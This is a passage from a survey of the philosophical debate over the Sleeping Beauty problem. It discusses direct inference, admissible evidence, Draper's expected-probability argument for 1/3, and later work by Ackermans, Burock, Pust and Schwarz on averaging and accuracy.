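Beauty can also easily avoid the ban by naming the time differently. On Sunday, she knows that she will have just woken at ten past eight on Monday. If she may not count the fact that this time is on Monday, the strongest property left to her is the Seminar's, and she should conclude before she even goes to sleep that the probability of heads is 1/3, which no thirder wants. She can escape this conclusion by calling the time "ten past eight tomorrow", because it is not trivial that tomorrow is Monday. But then, when she wakes, she can call the same time "ten past eight on the day after the experiment began". It is not trivial that this day is a Monday either, so she may count that fact and again draw Draper's inference to 1/2.

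Horgan could instead require Beauty to make inferences only about the present moment, which would give 1/2 on Sunday and 1/3 on waking. But he would need to explain why the present should be privileged, and a ban on trivial clauses does not explain that.

### Being awake as inadmissible evidence

Horgan may still be right that Beauty should not use Draper's inference. Ackermans offers a reason that does not depend on how anyone names a time. Ackermans is arguing against double halfers, but the same reasoning applies to Draper's inference.

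It starts from a principle of direct inference that Ackermans takes from Wallmann and Hawthorne (2020). Like Lewis's Principal Principle, this principle applies only if the rest of one's evidence is admissible. So besides finding a reference property that applies, we have to check whether the rest of what Beauty knows is admissible, including the fact that she is awake today.

It follows that either the coin lands tails or today is Monday. Wallmann and Hawthorne proved that learning "either this outcome or something else" raises the outcome's probability above its objective probability, unless that statement was already certain. For example, if tails starts at 1/2 and "tails or Monday" starts at 3/4, learning "tails or Monday" raises the probability of tails to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3.

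To apply this result, Beauty has to work out how probable "tails or Monday" would be if she did not know she was awake. Ackermans suggests that she imagine herself asleep and dreaming, but lucid enough to have rational credences. Nothing about her sleep depends on the coin, so the dreamer's credence in heads is 1/2. The dreamer cannot rule out that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, so she is not certain of "tails or Monday". Being awake therefore lowers the probability of heads, and Beauty cannot adopt 1/2 by direct inference.

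This establishes the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose the dreamer has credence *q* that it is Monday, independent of the coin toss. Once she takes into account that she is awake, her credence in heads becomes *q*/(1 + *q*). This formula has the same form as the one for Elga's argument without indifference. It gives 1/3 only if *q* is 1/2, so a thirder still has to justify treating Monday and Tuesday as equally likely.

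Horgan and Pust had earlier disagreed about whether Beauty can set aside the fact that she is awake. In *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2008), Horgan defended an argument in which Beauty first assigns a preliminary probability of 1/4 to "today is Tuesday and the coin lands heads", using only part of what she knows, and then updates on the rest. Pust had objected that this probability is zero, because Beauty could never be in a position to consider the statement when it was true. Horgan answered that this does not matter, because the probability measures how far the partial information supports the statement.

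Pust has a similar objection to the lucid dreamer. According to Pust, "tails or today is Monday" can count against an inference only if some rational person could change her credence by learning it. She would have to conditionalize on a belief about *today*, and Pust has argued that nobody can do this on any of the three main accounts of such beliefs. Ackermans replies that nobody has to make the change. We can instead compare a Beauty who is dreaming in one possible world with a Beauty who is awake in another, and ask what credence each should have given her evidence. Ackermans adds that several philosophers have worked out versions of conditionalization that allow for beliefs about today, and concludes that if Pust's argument rules them all out, the three accounts are probably at fault.

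Ackermans seems to have the stronger argument here. An observation can be evidence even if one could not have observed the alternative. Someone who survives a firing squad could not have found herself dead, but her survival is still good evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. The example doesn't settle the matter, because the survivor could wonder beforehand whether she would survive, whereas Beauty could not wonder on Sunday whether she would be awake *now*.

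An objectivist may be able to answer Draper's 2017 objection without the dreamer. Direct inference starts afresh from what Beauty knows at the time, so it can use evidence that had no earlier probability, the kind Draper described in 2010. This answer requires a reference property that includes both Beauty's being awake now and her being awake at this time on Monday. Draper later granted that adding the fact that Beauty is awakened today to the 2017 reference property can undercut the reason for 1/2.

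## Draper's own argument for 1/3 and the debate since, 2019 to 2026

Draper's own argument for 1/3, which appeared online in 2019, starts from an indefinite probability whose value Beauty does not know.

### Averaging over an unknown rate

Suppose the insurer has lost the claim rate for drivers under 25 and remembers only that it was either 10 or 14 per cent, with no reason to favour either. Reichenbach's principle covers only known probabilities, so the insurer cannot apply it to Maria. The sensible figure is 12 per cent, the average of the two possible rates weighted by how probable each is. Draper calls this kind of average an expected indefinite probability and argues that it is a reliable basis for direct inference.

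The defence of that thesis relies heavily on Thorn's work. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* modifies Kyburg's theory to deal with statistics that are true but uninformative. The insurer knows, for instance, that between 0 and 100 per cent of young drivers who passed their test on a Thursday make a claim. That range is no guide to anyone's risk, so the insurer should not give up a useful figure for young drivers because of it.

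Beauty also doesn't know which day it is. If today is Monday, the researchers wake her today in every run of the experiment, and the probability of heads among those runs is 1/2. If today is Tuesday, they wake her today only in the runs with tails, so the probability of heads is 0. To average the two values, Beauty needs the probability that today is Tuesday.

In a note, Draper works out the probability of a claim written Ut, which has probability 0 if the coin lands heads and 1/2 if it lands tails. "Today is Tuesday" fits that description. If heads has probability 1/2, then

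PROB(Ut) = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

A reason to give heads 1/2 is therefore also a reason to give Ut 1/4. But if Tuesday has probability 1/4, the expected probability of heads in runs with a waking today is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 0, which is 3/8 and not 1/2. If Beauty moves to 3/8, the probability of Tuesday rises to 5/16 and the average falls again, to 11/32. Only one value *h* for heads agrees with the average it leads to:

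*h* = 1/2 × (1 − (1 − *h*)/2), so *h* = 1/3

Whether or not Draper would arrange the steps in this way, they are enough to take an objectivist to 1/3.

The calculation resembles Elga's argument without the conditionalization, and like his it requires Monday and Tuesday to be equally probable given tails. An objectivist can at least support this assumption by counting, since half of all wakings in runs with tails fall on a Monday.

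Isaac Levi would not allow an inference from that count. He permits direct inference only when someone has selected the individual at random from the reference class, and nobody selects Beauty's present waking at random. Draper, like most objectivists, considers this too strict. But Levi's restriction solves a problem that Kyburg first noticed. Maria belongs to the class of drivers under 25 who either made a claim this year or are Maria. Nearly everyone in that class made a claim, and the property that defines it is logically stronger than "driver under 25". Under Reichenbach's principle, the insurer should therefore treat a claim from Maria as almost certain. Without Levi's restriction, objectivists need a separate rule against such artificial classes.

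Horgan was suspicious of putting "today" inside an indefinite probability, presumably because an indefinite probability is supposed to concern things of a kind, and today is one particular day. But "driver in Maria's village" also mentions a particular person, and her village has a claim rate even if the insurer does not know which village it is. In that case, the insurer could reasonably average the claim rates of the villages where she might live.

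### What happens to the reasons for 1/2

Draper also has to explain why Beauty should disregard the direct inferences that lead to 1/2. Draper uses a rule of "subproperty defeat", under which the logically stronger reference property prevails, as it does for Thorn. Draper defines "logically stronger" more narrowly than Thorn does, so every property that is stronger by Draper's definition is also stronger by Thorn's. Thorn might therefore want to extend the rule but has no reason to reject it.

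Draper follows Pollock in holding that a reason can no longer rebut another once something undercuts it. Two reasons that merely rebut each other leave Beauty with no answer, as in Pust's 2011 objection. But Draper's 2017 inference no longer counts against 1/3 once the fact that the researchers wake Beauty today undercuts it.

Draper also allows for indirect rebuttal, in which one reason conflicts with another only given a further claim. An argument that Tuesday has probability 1/3, even one that isn't about the coin, would count indirectly against giving heads 1/2, because if heads has probability 1/2, Tuesday has probability 1/4.

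In *Credence and self-location*, Peter Lewis (2010) tries to avoid the conflict by arguing that Beauty's credence that the coin lands heads should be 1/2, but her credence that the coin lands heads *and it is Monday* should be 1/3. Most writers give these claims the same credence, since Beauty knows on waking that if either is true, so is the other. Peter Lewis denies that a claim about what the world is like is a special kind of claim about one's position in it. His view lets Beauty keep conditionalization, the Reflection Principle and the Principal Principle.

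Peter Lewis rejects an assumption that Draper finds more obvious than his version of conditionalization. Draper would rather abandon his version of conditionalization, and that seems the better choice. If Beauty bets by Peter Lewis's credences, she will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads, but only 33 cents for one worth a dollar if it lands heads and today is Monday. Yet she knows that both tickets will pay out in exactly the same circumstances.

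### Counting runs or counting wakings

An average can also lead to 1/2, depending on what goes into it. Burock (2022), in *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*, calculates the expected share of Beauty's wakings that follow heads. In a single run this share is either 1 or 0, each with probability 1/2, so its expected value is 1/2. If Beauty goes through two runs, the share is 1 after two heads, 1/3 after one head and one tail, and 0 after two tails. The expected value is then

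1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/12

The expected fraction of awakenings that follow heads is 31/80, or about 0.39, for three runs, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows. Burock concludes that the long-run frequency argument supports 1/3 only if the experiment is repeated endlessly, and favours 1/2 for a single run.

His arithmetic is correct, but he gives every experiment the same weight, however many wakings it contains. Among the four equally likely results of two tosses, two heads produce two wakings, the mixed results produce three each, and two tails produce four. Four of these twelve wakings follow heads, which is 1/3. If we pool the wakings this way, the share that follows heads is the same for any number of runs.

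An objectivist has a reason to pool the wakings from different runs. The probability of heads for a coin tossed only once need not equal the frequency of heads, and likewise the indefinite probability of heads for a waking need not equal the share of wakings that follow heads in the one run that takes place. Draper notes that objectivists who appeal to long-run frequencies need not imagine one trial after another, because all the trials could take place at once. So we can picture an unlimited number of laboratories, each running the experiment once. A third of all their wakings follow heads, although the average of the laboratories' individual shares is 1/2. Burock's figures do not refute the inference to 1/3, but an objectivist who wants to use an expected probability has to justify choosing one way of averaging over the other.

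### Today's toss

Pust's discussion of Titelbaum's two-toss case raises the same difficulty. In that case, the researchers toss the coin again on Tuesday, and Beauty has to judge the probability that today's toss lands heads. One very simple direct inference gives 1/2, because today's toss is a fair toss on a day when Beauty is awake, and half of such tosses land heads.

Pust's other inference starts from the whole run:

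| Tosses on days when Beauty is awake | Probability of such a run | Probability that today's toss lands heads in such a run |
|---|---|---|
| One toss, which lands heads | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two tosses, tails and then heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two tosses, both tails | 1/4 | 0 |

The 1/2 in the middle row comes from indifference between the two days. Together the rows give the halfer's 5/8. Without that indifference, the total is still above 1/2 as long as Beauty gives some credence to its being Tuesday in a run of the second kind.

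Pust thinks that each inference defeats the other, again because their reference properties differ in arity. Direct inference therefore does not settle the probability that today's toss lands heads, so an answer above 1/2 is not a problem for double halfers. He does not defend Lewisian halfers in the same way, because no defensible assignment of chances gives a single Monday toss a 2/3 chance of landing heads.

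The two answers differ in the same way as Burock's averages. In eight typical runs, Beauty is awake for twelve tosses, six of which land heads. The share of heads is 1/2 if we pool the tosses, but 5/8 if we calculate the share for each run and then average those shares.

Thorn's method for combining conflicting rates would give 5/8 here, which thirders regard as wrong. A thirder who used the method to reach 1/3 in the ordinary version would have to accept 5/8 in this one.

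Ackermans argues that only one of Pust's inferences fails. Evidence is admissible or inadmissible only in relation to a particular claim, and these inferences rest on different claims. The runs in which Beauty is awake for only one toss, and it lands heads, are exactly those in which the Monday toss lands heads. By giving such runs probability 1/2, Pust assumes the halfer's answer to the original problem. For a thirder, Beauty's being awake today is inadmissible evidence about such runs, because it makes heads on Monday less probable. It doesn't make heads on today's toss less probable, because that toss comes after she wakes and does not affect whether she wakes.

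The double halfer has to say the reverse, that being awake is admissible evidence about Monday's toss but not about today's. Ackermans finds no argument for this in the literature. Titelbaum imagines the researchers letting Beauty toss the coin herself, and it is hard to believe that she should then expect heads.

Ackermans also points out that thirders need not rely on direct inference, because they have other arguments. An objectivist can use that reply less freely, since objectivists rely on direct inference to connect general probabilities to single cases. Draper therefore depends more on the claim about admissibility than an ordinary thirder does.

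### Evidence and accuracy

Even if Draper is right about the epistemic probability of heads, it may not follow that Beauty should wake with that credence. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, accepts that her evidence supports heads to degree 1/3 but argues that she should wake with credence 1/2. On his view, her credences on waking should depend on her earlier credences as well as her present evidence, and the drug prevents her from updating as an ideally rational person would.

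Schwarz asks which credences Beauty should choose on Sunday for her waking self if she wants them to be as accurate as possible. He measures accuracy by a "strictly proper" score, on which a person always expects her own credences to do better than any others. If Beauty considers only the Monday waking, she will choose certainty that it is Monday and credence 1/2 in heads. After tails, however, she will wake on Tuesday with the same credences and be certain of something false. She therefore has to consider both wakings after tails, and the result depends on how she weights them:

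| What Beauty maximises | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Resulting credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average accuracy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Expected total accuracy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Schwarz prefers average accuracy to total accuracy. In his main example, a machine destroys a sleeping man and recreates him on one moon if a coin lands heads, and on two moons if it lands tails. If the goal were total accuracy, the man should wake up with credence 2/3 in tails. For the same reason, someone undecided about a version of quantum physics in which people constantly split should grow more and more confident of it without any new evidence. Schwarz finds both results implausible.

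The example is of limited help with Beauty's case. If the coin lands heads, there is no man on the second moon, whereas Beauty exists on Tuesday even though she is asleep. Schwarz also suggests that the man's evidence supports 1/2, so the example does not show what to do when average accuracy and present evidence support different credences.

Schwarz holds, as David Lewis did, that Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. He concedes that bookmakers can exploit a Beauty who does this, as Draper and Pust argued in 2008, but he attributes this to her predicament and constructs a bet against thirders too. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a deal that pays her $8 if the coin lands heads and costs her $7 if it lands tails. At each waking she may then accept a second deal, which costs her $9 after heads and pays her $6 after tails. She receives the $6 only once,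 and only if she accepts at both wakings.

If a thirder is at least 3/4 confident that she would accept at her other waking, the second deal looks good to her, and she loses $1 however the coin lands. This weakens the argument from betting losses for 1/3, although she loses only if she expects to accept at her other waking, because if she expects to refuse then, she has no reason to accept at this one.

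### A Beauty who dreams

*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) uses the lucid dreamer from the earlier paper to argue against Lewisian halfers from their own principles. In this version, Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, before any waking. Lewis held that waking gives her no evidence about the coin, so he should agree that her credence in heads is still 1/2 while she dreams.

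Lewisian halfers also let Beauty conditionalize on evidence about what day it is when she learns that it is Monday. They should therefore let her conditionalize when waking rules out the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, which lowers her credence in heads below 1/2. To reach exactly 1/3, Ackermans uses Elga's restricted principle of indifference to split the dreamer's credence evenly between the days.

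A halfer might object that Beauty could never learn the opposite, that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, because the researchers would leave her asleep. Ackermans answers with another case, in which you know it is June but have no idea which day. Someone tosses a coin and will kill you in five seconds if it lands heads, unless today is the first. If you survive, conditionalization reduces your credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/31. It would be absurd to ignore your survival, as it would be in the firing squad case.

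The dream argument depends on whether the researchers erase Beauty's memory after heads, a detail that many authors had treated as unimportant. Elga's researchers erase it after every waking, and Lewis's erase it on Monday however the coin lands. In Schwarz's version, as in several others, they erase it only after tails. A dreamer on Tuesday after heads would then remember Monday, so a dreamer with no such memory could already rule out that it was Tuesday after heads and would learn nothing new by waking. Ackermans grants that the argument does not apply to that version.

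Schwarz's own method is sensitive to the same detail. If Beauty loses her memory of Monday even after heads, the credences she chooses on Sunday also determine what she thinks when she wakes on Wednesday, so the average includes Wednesday. Ackermans calculates that the method then gives 1/3 in Lewis's version and 3/7 in Elga's. This is a serious fault, because Beauty knows on waking that it is not Wednesday.

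Ackermans repairs the method by averaging only over moments that Beauty cannot tell apart, which restores 1/2 in all three versions. But the repaired method no longer gives 1/2 if Beauty also cares how accurate she will be after learning that it is Monday. If her accuracy before and after learning this counts equally, and is measured by the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42. The exact figure depends on the weights and the score. Schwarz could reply that only her accuracy before she learns the day should count, but he would then have to explain why someone who cares about accuracy should ignore how accurate she will be a few minutes later.
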